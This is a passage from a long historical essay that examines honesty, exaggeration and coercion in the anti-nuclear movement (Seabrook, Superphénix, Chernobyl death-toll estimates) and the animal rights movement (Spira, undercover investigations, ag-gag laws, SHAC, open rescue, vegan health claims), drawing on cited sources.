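New England activists founded the Clamshell Alliance in July 1976 to stop a two-reactor plant at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast. They took the idea from Wyhl, West Germany, where protesters had occupied a reactor site and the plant's backers had abandoned the project. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986), a study based on fieldwork inside the Alliance, reports that 28,000 people forced their way onto the Wyhl site in 1975 and held it for more than a year.

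Anyone who wanted to occupy Seabrook first had to attend five to seven hours of training in nonviolence, with discussions and role plays. Trainees then joined an "affinity group" of about eight to fifteen people who planned together and looked after one another. According to Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook*, the organisers also gave their plans to the police, the National Guard and the electricity company in advance. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people walked onto the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. Hundreds refused bail and stayed in National Guard armouries for almost two weeks, until the governor agreed to terms for their release. Within a year, activists elsewhere had started three dozen similar groups.

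A local newspaper described the Seabrook occupiers as "completely regimented". One occupier, writing in Clamshell Alliance's *The 1977 Seabrook Occupation* (2024), preferred "disciplined" because nobody was following orders. Some radicals thought there was too much discipline. Fifth Estate's *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?* complained that the Alliance had kept its own people from climbing or cutting the fence.

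Members were stricter about honesty among themselves than in their pamphlets, which collected nearly every worst case anyone had reported about nuclear power. Downey found that they valued accurate minutes partly because they saw misrepresenting a meeting as a hidden form of coercion.

The Alliance made decisions by consensus, so a few objectors could block any plan. This stopped rash proposals but made the group slow. In 1978, when more than 5,000 people had trained for the next occupation, the state's attorney general, Thomas Rath, offered the site for a legal rally instead. The press was already warning of "terrorists", and all but one of the local landowners had withdrawn permission to gather on their land. The Alliance's coordinating committee accepted the offer without properly consulting the local groups. About 20,000 people came to the rally, but many members felt betrayed. In Clamshell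 Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, a committee member who supported the decision admits that the organisation never recovered.

In January 1979 an Alliance congress considered 55 proposals and passed none of them. In March the members agreed that a 90% vote could break a deadlock. In June one faction proposed cutting the fence and wearing helmets and gas masks. Others considered this plan violent or likely to provoke violence. Neither side could reach 90%, so the faction set up the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which required only a 75% vote.

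The coalition's two occupations failed. In October 1979, 400 police officers used water cannon, tear gas and some clubs to keep out 3,000 people, and the following May 900 officers turned back 1,800. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, written by a former member of the Alliance's staff, says the state now looked better to the public than the demonstrators did. That is one participant's impression, not a poll result, but attendance also fell. The Alliance's rules had kept its members from cutting a fence in its name but had not prevented them from leaving. By Downey's account, both groups had disbanded by the end of 1981.

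### Creys-Malville and the rockets at Superphénix

The French government was building Superphénix, the world's largest fast breeder reactor, at Creys-Malville, east of Lyon. A breeder turns uranium into plutonium that can be used as fuel. Superphénix was cooled with liquid sodium, which burns in air. About 50 nearby municipalities and some 1,300 scientists in the Geneva region opposed it. In the summer of 1976, about 20,000 people occupied the site.

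A demonstration by some 50,000 people on 31 July 1977 turned violent. Riot police fired grenades, one of which killed Vital Michalon, a teacher. Two other demonstrators were maimed, one losing a foot and the other a hand. Pastural reports in *Twentieth anniversary of the death of Vital Michalon*, made for French regional television, that the authorities first claimed Michalon had died of a heart attack. Three days after the demonstration, a minister announced that construction would continue. Schneider (2009), in *Fast Breeder Reactors in France*, calls the day a "profound trauma" for the French movement.

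On the night of 18 January 1982, somebody fired at least five rockets at the unfinished Superphénix breeder reactor in France. They injured nobody and left a hole 14 inches deep in a concrete wall three and a half feet thick. Multinational Monitor's *French Nuclear Reactor Hit by Protest Missiles* (1982) reported that an anonymous caller told a news agency the aim was to delay construction and reopen the debate. The main local opposition group said it did not advocate such methods, but blamed the attackers' despair on the new Socialist government, which had broken a promise to halt the breeder programme. In 2003, after the reactor had closed, Chaïm Nissim admitted responsibility. He was a Swiss environmentalist who had sat in Geneva's cantonal parliament for the Greens since the attack.

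The rockets had little to do with the closure of Superphénix. After starting up in 1985, the reactor suffered a major sodium leak, an air leak that contaminated the sodium, and the collapse of its turbine hall roof under snow. Over its lifetime it produced less than 7% of the electricity it could have produced at full power. Construction cost 26 billion francs, 80% more than planned. Swiss and French opponents persuaded France's highest administrative court to cancel the reactor's restart licence in 1991, and the court annulled a later permit in February 1997. That June, a new government that included the Greens, who had put closure first in their election platform, announced it would abandon the reactor. Schneider says some senior managers at the state electricity company had long thought it a costly mistake.

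Force seems to have worked at Wyhl, where local farmers and winegrowers supported the occupation and a court blocked construction in 1977. At Seabrook, the landowners withdrew just before the decisive action. Local support was not enough at Creys-Malville, because the central government made the decision and hardly needed local consent. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compared 18 industrial countries before 1986 and likewise found that the movement's effect depended on public opinion, divisions among elites, political institutions and how achievable its goals were.

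### How many people did Chernobyl kill?

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and burned for ten days. By 2005, about 50 people were known to have died from its radiation, most of them emergency workers. Estimates of the eventual death toll run from 4,000 to almost a million. Nobody can count the deaths directly, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer.

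Scientists therefore calculate the deaths, usually with the linear no-threshold model, which makes the same assumption as Pauling's fallout totals, that every dose adds a proportional risk. Doses are measured in sieverts, and adding up everyone's dose gives a collective dose in person-sieverts. If 10 million people each receive 0.01 sieverts, the collective dose is 100,000 person-sieverts. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the number of deaths is

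100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000.

Each person's added risk is 1 in 2,000. About 2.5 million of the 10 million people will die of cancer anyway, so the 5,000 extra deaths raise the total by 0.2%, which no health survey could reliably detect. The model would give the same 5,000 deaths if 100 million people each received a tenth of the dose. If doses below 0.02 sieverts did no harm, there would be no extra deaths in either case.

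The US National Academy of Sciences judged in 2006 that the evidence points to some risk even at low doses of radiation, but that its estimates of that risk could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Green (2014), who edits the anti-nuclear newsletter *Nuclear Monitor*, notes in *Chernobyl* that two international radiation bodies advise against using collective doses to estimate total deaths. Green replies that there is no other way to get an estimate, and that uncertainty about the risk does not make it zero.

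Most published estimates use this method and differ mainly in whom they include. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight United Nations agencies and three governments, gave the lowest estimate. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), the press release for the Forum's report, began by saying that "up to 4000 people could eventually die". It explained only later that this figure covered the 600,000 most exposed people: emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the worst-affected areas. The Forum expected about 5,000 further deaths among roughly 5 million people with lower doses, according to The Moscow Times' *Greenpeace Challenges UN on Chernobyl*.

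The estimated death toll from Chernobyl grows as the count includes more people. A report commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament, Greens/EFA (2006), projected 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. The physicist Richard Garwin, who supported nuclear power, reached a similar figure by multiplying a worldwide dose of 600,000 person-sieverts by the Academy's risk of 5.7% per sievert (Garwin 2006, *The Real Toll Of Chernobyl Remains Hidden In Background Noise*).

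| Estimate | People included | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum headline, 2005 | 600,000 most exposed | Dose times risk | Up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization, 2006 | Contaminated areas of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia | Dose times risk | Up to 9,000 |
| WHO's cancer agency, 2006 | Europe | Dose times risk | About 16,000 (6,700 to 38,000) |
| Garwin | World | Dose times risk | 34,200 |
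| Greens/EFA | World | Dose times risk | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Greenpeace, 2006 | Europe | Projection from Belarusian cancer statistics | 93,000 |
| Yablokov and colleagues, 2009 | World | Increases in deaths from many diseases | 985,000 |

The first five rows are compatible with one another. Someone who doubts that tiny doses do any harm can reasonably count only the most exposed groups, as long as they tell the reader who they left out.

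Greenpeace (2006) instead projected about 270,000 cancers, 93,000 of them fatal, from national cancer statistics in Belarus. Recorded cancer also rises when a population ages or doctors look harder for it, so this method can easily attribute too many cancers to radiation. Divided by Garwin's worldwide dose, 93,000 deaths would imply a risk of 15.5% per sievert. That is 2.7 times the Academy's estimate but just inside its margin of error, so the number is high but not absurd. Greenpeace also suggested that some 200,000 people might already have died of Chernobyl-related illnesses, including heart disease. Its campaigner Jan van de Putte conceded that there was "no accepted methodology" for counting such deaths, according to UNIAN's *Chernobyl death toll underestimated says Greenpeace*.

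The highest figure, 985,000 deaths, comes from a book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov, also an editor of the Greenpeace report, and two colleagues in Belarus. They attributed to the accident all the increase in deaths from a wide range of diseases, including many with no known link to radiation. But the collapse of the Soviet Union also shortened many lives through poverty, alcohol and failing health care. With Garwin's dose estimate, their figure implies 1.6 deaths per sievert, almost 30 times the Academy's risk estimate. They rejected calculations from dose, partly because they distrusted the official measurements, but they then needed another way to separate the effects of radiation from other causes of death. Green, a critic of the industry, does not include their figure among the credible estimates.

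### Monbiot's challenge to Caldicott

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan. On 30 March the British environmental journalist George Monbiot debated the accident with Helen Caldicott, by then probably the world's best-known anti-nuclear campaigner. He asked for the sources of her claims about radiation. According to Monbiot (2011), *Evidence Meltdown*, she sent him nine documents, none of them scientific publications. One of them, a press release, mentioned the National Academy of Sciences' report on low-level radiation, which she urged him to read. He read all 423 pages and found that the report contradicted her, for example on inherited disease, a danger Pauling also seems to have overestimated.

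Caldicott had also relied on the figure of 985,000 deaths. The New York Academy of Sciences, which had published the English edition of Yablokov's book, told Monbiot that no one had peer-reviewed the translation. Monbiot concluded that the movement he had once belonged to had "misled the world".

Caldicott (2011) made two fair points in her reply, *How Nuclear Apologists Mislead World over Radiation*. The National Academy did say that no dose is known to be safe, and radioactive material that people swallow or inhale can concentrate in organs such as the thyroid. But she defended Yablokov's total, and argued that dismissing it meant dismissing hundreds of studies in Slavic languages. She also claimed that the World Health Organization (WHO) had made no statements on radiation and health since 1959, when it signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose task includes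 promoting nuclear power, but her own article cites a 2005 WHO report on Chernobyl. She described the agreement as a veto, but it required the two agencies to consult each other.

Monbiot replied two days later that she had still not supplied the sources and had attributed to him a phrase he had never used. He was right about most of the specific claims, but his account was incomplete. He reported that a United Nations committee had found no persuasive evidence of health effects in the general population other than thyroid cancer, but he did not tell readers that the standard model predicts thousands of deaths too scattered to detect.

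There is no sign that Caldicott disbelieved what she said, so she was exaggerating rather than lying. But she was careless about evidence for many years, and a former supporter had to correct her in a newspaper because no anti-nuclear organisation did.

### Why reassurance did not work

Campaigners had reasons to suspect officials, from the fallout dispute to the false account of Michalon's death. The Soviet government hid the scale of the Chernobyl accident, as even the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, acknowledges. Shlyakhter and Wilson argue in *Chernobyl* that Soviet secrecy damaged both reactor safety and public health. By the time of Monbiot's article, there had been 6,848 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children. The authorities could have prevented almost all of them by stopping families from drinking contaminated milk, though most of the patients survived.

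The Chernobyl Forum's publicity then gave critics a new grievance. According to Scientific American's *Contentious Calculation* (2006), the press release presented a death toll of 4,000 as a new result from more than 100 scientists, although the figure came from a 1996 paper by seven. Edwards (2006), in *Chernobyl's death toll*, reports that a WHO radiation scientist later called the release a "political communication tool", and that the nuclear agency said it had highlighted the low total to counter much higher ones. This is selective omission, with the same excuse that campaigners use. Garwin called the Forum's report deceptive and compared the industry's attitude to that of the tobacco companies.

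Exaggerating the danger also hurt people. The Chernobyl Forum called damage to mental health the largest public health problem caused by the accident, and blamed it partly on a lack of accurate information. It found "paralyzing fatalism" among residents who believed that radiation had doomed them. Campaigners who presented deformed children as victims of the accident without evidence of a link probably added to that fear. But accurate information often failed to help because residents no longer trusted the officials who provided it.

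### What stopped the reactors

Economic conditions did more than protest to curb reactor building in the United States. Electricity demand grew more slowly than expected after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 onwards. Many of these cancellations came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* argues that the industry's early decline led politicians to defend it so visibly that they provoked the protests at Seabrook.

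The effects of protest and cost are hard to separate, however, because delay is expensive for a company that has borrowed to build. Seabrook's opponents fought rate increases and held up its operating licence by questioning whether the crowded beaches nearby could be evacuated. The company cancelled one of the two reactors and went bankrupt in 1988, but the other reactor has run since 1990. These lawful methods probably cost the owners more than the occupations did, although the occupations had made the plant a national issue.

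Worldwide, construction starts fell from 40 in 1975 to 13 in 1985, so Chernobyl accelerated a decline that was well under way.

Germany's exit owed more to politics and accidents. Cost explains little, because the reactors were already built and profitable. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. She reversed course within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. That month the Greens won the premiership of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, and in June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Fukushima alone was not enough to cause the exit, because France kept its reactors. In Germany, 35 years of campaigning had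 prepared a party and the public to act on the accident.

Monbiot feared in 2011 that Germany would replace its reactors with coal power. Wind and solar grew enough that coal generation also fell, but it could have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open.

By 2025 opinion had moved in the industry's favour. About six in ten Americans supported nuclear power, and President Donald Trump set a goal of quadrupling the country's capacity by 2050. Belgium repealed its phase-out law, and the World Bank ended its long-standing ban on financing reactors. In January 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in 2025, and Germany has not reopened any of its own.

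This recovery happened mainly because governments wanted secure electricity after the gas crisis, low-carbon power and supplies for new data centres. Disputed health claims had little to do with it. No government is known to have reversed an anti-nuclear policy because somebody discredited a death toll, and Germany voted for its exit less than three months after Monbiot's article. The movement lost some persuasive supporters, including Monbiot, Mark Lynas and Stewart Brand, who all came to favour nuclear power, mainly because they thought coal was worse. Times Higher Education's *The Doomsday Machine* observes that most countries were backing away from nuclear power anyway. Exaggeration hurt anti-nuclear campaigners less than it might have, because their case did not rest on any one estimate but also on the fact that reactors had exploded and officials had been caught playing down the consequences.

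## Animal rights: undercover work, intimidation and health claims, 1976 to 2026

People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, most of them raised on factory farms. Anyone who thinks that animals' suffering matters nearly as much as human suffering will see this as a catastrophe already in progress, so animal rights activists do not need to predict one. No single vote or deadline will decide the issue, so these campaigners will still need the public's trust next year and lack one of the better excuses for deception. Waiting is no easier for them, though, because animals die every day that a campaign takes.

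The philosopher Peter Singer gave the modern movement its best-known argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Since then, activists have bargained with companies, lied to get inside them, threatened their staff, and told the public that giving up meat has no drawbacks.

### Henry Spira's bargains

Henry Spira, a former merchant seaman and union activist, took a course that Singer taught at New York University in 1974. He then looked for an injustice that was easy to describe and an opponent he could beat. He chose the American Museum of Natural History in New York, where publicly funded researchers had spent 17 years surgically mutilating cats and observing their sexual behaviour. Spira told Davey (1995), in *Henry Spira*, that museum officials refused to talk to his group in 1976, so the group turned to advertisements and demonstrations that hurt the museum's image and threatened its budget.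 After 18 months the museum dismantled the laboratories.

His next target was the cosmetics company Revlon, which used the Draize test, in which technicians put a substance into rabbits' eyes and record the damage. Spira suggested other ways to test products, but Revlon's representatives talked and did nothing. In 1980 he ran full-page newspaper advertisements that read, "How many rabbits does Revlon blind for beauty's sake?" A new executive took over the talks and settled within weeks. By Spira's account, Revlon agreed to pay Rockefeller University $500,000 over two years to look for alternatives.

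Spira's advertisements were coercive in the broad sense, because they made it harder for companies to refuse. But a company had a reason to give in only if it believed that the attacks would then stop, so Spira thanked companies that cooperated and left them alone afterwards. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which became the movement's best-known group, kept attacking Procter & Gamble after it had cooperated with him. Activists quarrelled over this, because a company that is still attacked after making a concession has little reason to make another.

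The same reasoning explains his strictness about facts. His nine-point plan, printed in Animal People's *Strategies for Activists from the Campaign Files of Henry Spira* (1997), includes the rule "Never deceive the media or the public." It also includes advice to check everything at its source, not to exaggerate, and not to divide the world into saints and sinners. Spira worked from his apartment with almost no organisation behind him, and a single false figure would have let a large company change the subject. He also relied on help from people on the opposing side, who would have risked a good deal by talking to someone careless. According to The Vegan RD's *Ten Tips for Animal Activists Based on the Life of Henry Spira* (2009), his opponents widely respected him and sometimes liked him.

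It is harder to say how much he achieved. *Lessons of Life and Death*, a Marxists Internet Archive review of Singer's biography of him, credits Spira and his fellow activists with every tube of toothpaste sold as free of animal testing, which is too generous to one group of campaigners. Spira claimed less, telling Davey in 1995 that the Draize test still existed but that, by some figures, the number of animals in laboratory tests had fallen by about half. Cheaper and faster methods probably also contributed to that fall, though his campaigns had helped pay for the research behind some of them. Activists who wanted to abolish animal testing disliked his method, which had saved only 60 cats at the museum.

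### The Silver Spring monkeys

Alex Pacheco founded PETA with Ingrid Newkirk in 1980. The following year he went to work in a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, without revealing why he was there. The psychologist Edward Taub had cut sensory nerves in monkeys' arms to study whether the animals could learn to use the limbs again. Pacheco photographed the monkeys and their dirty cages and brought in five expert witnesses. Police then raided the laboratory, removed the monkeys and charged Taub with 17 counts of cruelty (Colwell 2026, *Fielding the Truth*).

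A judge convicted Taub on six counts, a retrial reduced them to one, and in 1983 Maryland's highest court threw out the last because the state's cruelty law did not apply to federally funded research. Taub accused Pacheco of staging some of the photographs while Taub was on holiday, but nobody proved it. Taub's research led to a treatment that helps stroke patients recover the use of an arm.

Even so, the case and a second scandal over stolen videotapes helped persuade Congress in 1985 to strengthen the Animal Welfare Act and require laboratories to set up committees to review experiments on animals. Pacheco had deceived his employer, but the police could check his claims by entering the building.

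Animal groups have since sent many investigators to take jobs on farms and in slaughterhouses. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States released footage of workers at a California slaughterhouse using forklifts to move cows too sick to stand. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, the largest meat recall in American history at the time, and in 2009 the government banned the slaughter of all such cows. Fear of contaminated meat probably contributed as much to this response as sympathy for the cows. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) had a similar effect. Sinclair wrote it after seven weeks undercover in Chicago's meat industry, hoping readers would care about the workers. Readers worried about their food instead, and Congress passed a meat inspection law.

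### Ag-gag laws and the right to lie to an employer

Farm states responded by trying to keep cameras out. In 1990 Kansas made it a crime to film inside an animal facility without the owner's consent and with intent to damage the business. Other states passed similar laws, particularly after 2011, when the food writer Mark Bittman named them "ag-gag" laws. Colwell counts six states that now have them. The backlash came from the industry and its allies in state legislatures, not from the public, and there is little sign that investigators have lost their audience's trust by lying to employers.

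The legal dispute is about which lies a government may punish. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech can therefore give a lie some protection, but a state may still punish one that causes a legally recognised harm. Farm owners say the harm is trespass, because investigators get onto their land only by lying to them. Animal groups reply that owners actually fear the publication of true footage.

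An earlier case suggests that courts may award little in damages for the lie itself. In 1992 ABC television reporters lied on job applications so that they could film how the supermarket chain Food Lion handled meat. A jury awarded the company $5.5 million, but only $2 of that remained after an appeals court ruled in 1999.

Federal appeals courts each cover several states, and they have disagreed about the ag-gag laws:

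| Year | Court | Law | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ninth Circuit | Idaho | Struck down bans on lying to enter and on filming, but upheld a ban on lying to get a job with intent to cause harm |
| 2021 | Eighth Circuit | Iowa, 2012 | Upheld a ban on lying to enter, but struck down a ban on lying to get a job |
| 2021 | Tenth Circuit | Kansas | Struck down bans on entering by deception, or filming, with intent to damage the business |
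| 2023 | Fourth Circuit | North Carolina | Stopped the state from using four provisions against newsgathering |
| 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Iowa, 2019 | Upheld narrower bans on lying to enter and lying to get a job |
| 2026 | Eighth Circuit | Iowa, 2021 | Upheld extra penalties for trespassers who film, even on property otherwise open to the public |

Iowa has twice tried to ban lying in job applications. The judges objected to the 2012 version because it could have criminalized an applicant for exaggerating her exercise routine. The narrower 2019 version covers only lies that would reasonably have led the employer to reject the applicant, and only when she intends to cause physical or economic harm or some other injury.

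The Eighth and Ninth Circuits have both accepted a ban on lying to get a farm job, the lie that undercover investigators most often tell. The Ninth Circuit let Idaho punish the lie when the person intends to harm the business, so Colwell's description of the Eighth as the only appeals court to uphold laws of this kind is too simple. An investigator could still argue that she meant only to expose cruelty, but a prosecutor could answer that she knew the footage would hurt sales.

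The laws also deter investigations even when no one is convicted. PETA dropped a plan to investigate laboratories at the University of North Carolina because it feared prosecution, according to AgriNews (2023). It won its case against that state's law, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in October 2023, as the ABA Journal reports. Investigators still risk prison in Iowa, where the law that the Eighth Circuit upheld in April 2026 carries up to two years for a first offence and up to five for a second, according to Simpson, in *PETA Strikes Out in Challenge to Iowa “Ag Gag” Law*.

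### The Animal Liberation Front

British activists founded the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) in 1976. It has no membership list or central office. Any small group can break into a laboratory, free the animals or destroy equipment, and claim the action for the ALF if they follow its published guidelines and take precautions against harming people or animals. The ALF has no leaders who could expel a person for breaking these rules.

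In 1984 the ALF stole researchers' own videotapes from the University of Pennsylvania, which was probably its most effective action. The tapes showed scientists injuring baboons' heads and joking about it. PETA cut some 60 hours of tape into a 26-minute film, edited so that the misconduct looked worse. Federal officials later said the film greatly overstated the laboratory's faults, but their own investigation found serious violations of animal care rules. In 1985 activists occupied government offices for four days, and the government suspended the laboratory's funding.

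In November 1984, the ALF falsely told newspapers that it had poisoned Mars bars in British shops, in protest at the company's funding of tooth-decay experiments on monkeys. Shops withdrew the bars, reportedly costing Mars £3 million, before the group admitted the hoax. The hoax was both deceptive and coercive. It also frightened parents and shoppers who had nothing to do with the experiments, and made the ALF look like a group that might poison children.

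### The campaign against Huntingdon

Huntingdon Life Sciences, in Cambridgeshire, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. In 1997 British television broadcast undercover footage of its staff punching and shaking beagles. Because of the film, the company lost customers and two employees were convicted of crimes. In 1999 a group of activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to force the company to close.

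They had reason to think they could, because some of them had already helped to close a beagle breeder and a farm that bred cats for laboratories, through long campaigns of protest and harassment. Against Huntingdon, they mostly targeted the businesses it depended on, such as its bank, insurers, stockbrokers, customers and suppliers, rather than the company's own sites. A bank had little reason to put up with trouble for the sake of a client that brought in so little money.

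SHAC held lawful protests and published the names and addresses of its targets. Some supporters also damaged homes and cars, sent hoax bombs, and falsely accused people of child abuse in letters to their neighbours. In 2001 masked men beat Huntingdon's managing director outside his house. Colwell notes that the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks American extremists, attributed no deaths to either SHAC or the ALF.

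The campaign nearly succeeded by the group's measure. Huntingdon's shares fell from more than £1 before the 1997 film to a few pence by 2001. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew its loan in January 2001, and an American investment bank rescued the company at the last moment but later withdrew too. Huntingdon then lost brokers, its auditor and its insurer.

Huntingdon survived mainly because the British government decided to keep it going. The Bank of England gave it an account and a government department insured it. The company moved its shares to the United States, where investors could more easily stay anonymous. It also kept many customers, because regulators required animal tests before companies could sell new drugs. A family farm could simply close, as the Hall family's did in Staffordshire in 2005. The Halls stopped breeding guinea pigs after six years of harassment, during which activists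 stole a relative's body from a churchyard. Four people later went to prison for their part in the campaign, but the farm did not reopen.

Coercion therefore worked against small businesses and failed against a company that the state was willing to protect. It also gave the government a reason to act. In 2005 Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to harm an animal research organisation by using unlawful acts or threats to interfere with its contracts. The US Congress responded directly to SHAC's choice of targets with the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006, which extended an older law to cover threats against people and companies connected with an animal business.

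A New Jersey jury convicted six of SHAC's leaders in March 2006 under the weaker law of 1992, and they received between one and six years in prison. Colwell credits the new Act with those convictions, but Congress passed it months after the verdict. In Britain, a judge sentenced seven more activists in 2009 to between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail, and SHAC closed in 2014.

Animal research in Britain did not decline. Scientists carried out about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2000 and 4.1 million in 2013, although much of the rise came from breeding genetically modified mice. Supporters of animal research, who had mostly kept quiet, marched through Oxford in 2006. Colwell writes that the harassment turned public opinion away from the animal rights movement. Researchers have since run experiments on how protests about animals and food affect the public, and these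 are better evidence on that claim than the history of a single campaign.

Huntingdon merged into a larger company, Envigo, in 2015. In 2021 a PETA investigator with a camera worked undercover for seven months at a site in Virginia where Envigo bred beagles. Federal inspectors found dozens of violations there, a court ordered the release of about 4,000 dogs, and Envigo pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay more than $35 million. The investigator's evidence, which inspectors could confirm, had helped to do more for the animals than years of threats. But this was not the victory SHAC had wanted, because Envigo had already sold the old Huntingdon laboratories.

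### Open rescue

Direct Action Everywhere, founded in California in 2013, takes animals from farms as the ALF did, but publicly identifies the people who took them, a practice activists call open rescue. It is close to civil disobedience, although the rescuers usually plead not guilty and argue that the law allows them to help a suffering animal. They want a trial so that a jury will hear about conditions on the farm.

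Prosecutors dropped or lost most of the early cases, according to The Intercept (2023). In 2022, for example, a Utah jury acquitted the group's co-founder, Wayne Hsiung, and another activist who had taken two sick piglets from a pig farm. The following year, a jury in Sonoma County, California, convicted Hsiung of trespass and conspiracy over mass entries to two farms, and he became the first of the group's open rescuers to go to jail. In November 2025 a judge ordered him to pay the farms $191,704, according to the Sonoma County District Attorney's *DxE Co-Founder Ordered to Pay $191,704 in Restitution* (2025). An appeals court then reversed the conviction, and the state dismissed the charges in August 2026, according to the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal* (2026).

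Another Sonoma jury convicted Zoe Rosenberg, aged 23, in October 2025 for taking chickens from a slaughterhouse owned by the poultry company Perdue. She was sentenced to 90 days in jail, 60 of which she could serve in alternatives such as house arrest, and told reporters that she had no regrets, according to Fortune (2025). Although the tactic is called "open rescue", she testified that she had disguised herself as a worker, with a fake badge, before posting a video of what she had done. The Sonoma County District Attorney's *Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days Jail After Jury Trial Conviction* accuses her group of building its cruelty claims on "selective omissions". That is a prosecutor's view of a defendant, but it identifies the tactic's weak point, since a rescuer who asks a jury to excuse a trespass needs to be believed about why she did it.

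English juries may also care about openness because theft and some forms of burglary require dishonesty. UK Human Rights Blog's *Activists cleared of “burglary” after rescuing beagle puppies bred for laboratory testing* (2026) reports that a defence lawyer asked the jury to separate "disobedience" from "dishonesty". The jurors deliberated for more than nine hours and acquitted all five defendants.

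Most open rescues save only a few animals. The largest success connected with the tactic came at Ridglan Farms in Wisconsin, which bred beagles for research. Hsiung and two others drew attention to the farm by taking three dogs from it in 2017, but closing it took a court petition and sworn evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charges against them in 2024, shortly before the trial, and activists then asked a court to investigate the farm. A judge found probable cause to believe that Ridglan had broken cruelty laws and appointed a special prosecutor. In October 2025 the farm agreed to give up its breeding licence to avoid prosecution. The last dogs left on 12 August 2026, bringing the total released since May to more than 2,100, according to *Ridglan Farms beagles* (Polcyn, 2026).

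### Do vegan diets carry health costs?

Some vegan advocates want people to believe that giving up animal products involves no sacrifice. In her 2023 essay *EA vegan advocacy is not truthseeking*, the independent researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand accused them of dishonesty. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement with many vegan members that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Van Nostrand posted the essay on the movement's forum and on LessWrong, a site devoted to better reasoning.

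Van Nostrand thinks that most people can manage a vegan diet with blood tests and supplements, but that for many it means some loss of health, money or enjoyment of food, or extra effort. She complained that advocates had made these drawbacks so unpleasant to discuss that young effective altruists were giving up animal products without hearing about vitamin B12 or iron. She blamed a few people for lying and many more for habits that had the same effect, such as attacking claims she had not made, or citing weak studies and dropping them when someone checked.

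One of her examples was an article in favour of vegan cat food. It relied on a review of earlier research, and she found that only four of the reviewed studies, covering 39 animals in total, had used blood tests. More than half of those animals had eaten vegetarian rather than vegan food. When she pointed this out, the author switched to another study and then to a theoretical argument he could have made at the start.

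Her most serious example concerned estimates given to donors, not nutrition. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, published estimates of how much good handing out leaflets about veganism did. By her account, its staff admitted in private that the estimates were poor, but they disavowed them in public only after a hostile article appeared in late 2016, and then only half-heartedly. If she is right, the group knowingly left donors with a false impression, which is much worse than citing a bad study.

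Readers then checked her work and found that some of it was inaccurate. She had asked a commenter, Martín Soto, whether people should share true information about vegan nutrition. She reported that he wanted to suppress public discussion and thought badly informed veganism was a "made-up problem". Soto replied that she had misrepresented him. He had said he did not doubt other people's bad experiences, and he objected mainly to how she framed hers. He did argue that private conversation suited the purpose better, so she had exaggerated a real disagreement. She added a link to his objection but kept her summary. A reader who compared several of her descriptions with the originals later called the one about the made-up problem "clearly false" and voted against including the essay in LessWrong's annual selection of its best posts.

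She also criticised people for citing the Adventist Health Study-2, which followed more than 70,000 members of a church that encourages vegetarianism, as though it were close to a randomised trial. One of them replied, under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *EA vegan advocacy is not truthseeking*, that he had not described it that way. Vegans in the study died at 0.85 times the rate of meat-eaters, with a margin of error from 0.73 to 1.01. This is weak evidence for vegan diets and is also compatible with no difference. Van Nostrand had written that the results pointed against vegan diets because people who ate fish did slightly better than vegans, but that gap was far too small to mean anything.

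Another reader caught a mistake in Van Nostrand's best statistic, her claim that about 20% of people who tried vegetarian or vegan diets quit because of their health. She had based it on a survey by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocacy. About 84% of people who had tried these diets had given them up, and 29% of those reported at least one health problem from a list that ran from iron deficiency to depression. Multiplying the two gives 24% of everyone who had tried, or roughly 20% counting only people who recovered soon after eating meat again. But the survey had asked only whether people had these problems while on the diet. Someone who was depressed for other reasons, and gave up veganism after breaking up with a vegan partner, would count. Van Nostrand thanked the reader and corrected the post.

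Both sides were careless at times, but people in the community corrected the errors within days, which did not happen with Helen Caldicott's claims about radiation. Several vegans also supported Van Nostrand. One, an advocate for more than six years, wrote that new vegans will discover the difficulties anyway, and that if vegans do not mention them first, their opponents will look more honest. A meat-eater said that he no longer believed anything vegan advocates told him, because checking every claim took too long. Others said, correctly, that the meat industry also misleads people and has far more money, but new vegans still need to know about B12.

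Blunter pressure seems to have worked in the same community. Van Nostrand, citing one of the organisers, wrote that Direct Action Everywhere had threatened to disrupt an effective altruism conference in 2015 if it served meat, and that this was a major reason why later conferences had not. The organisers could easily avoid trouble by not serving meat, and many attendees were already sympathetic.

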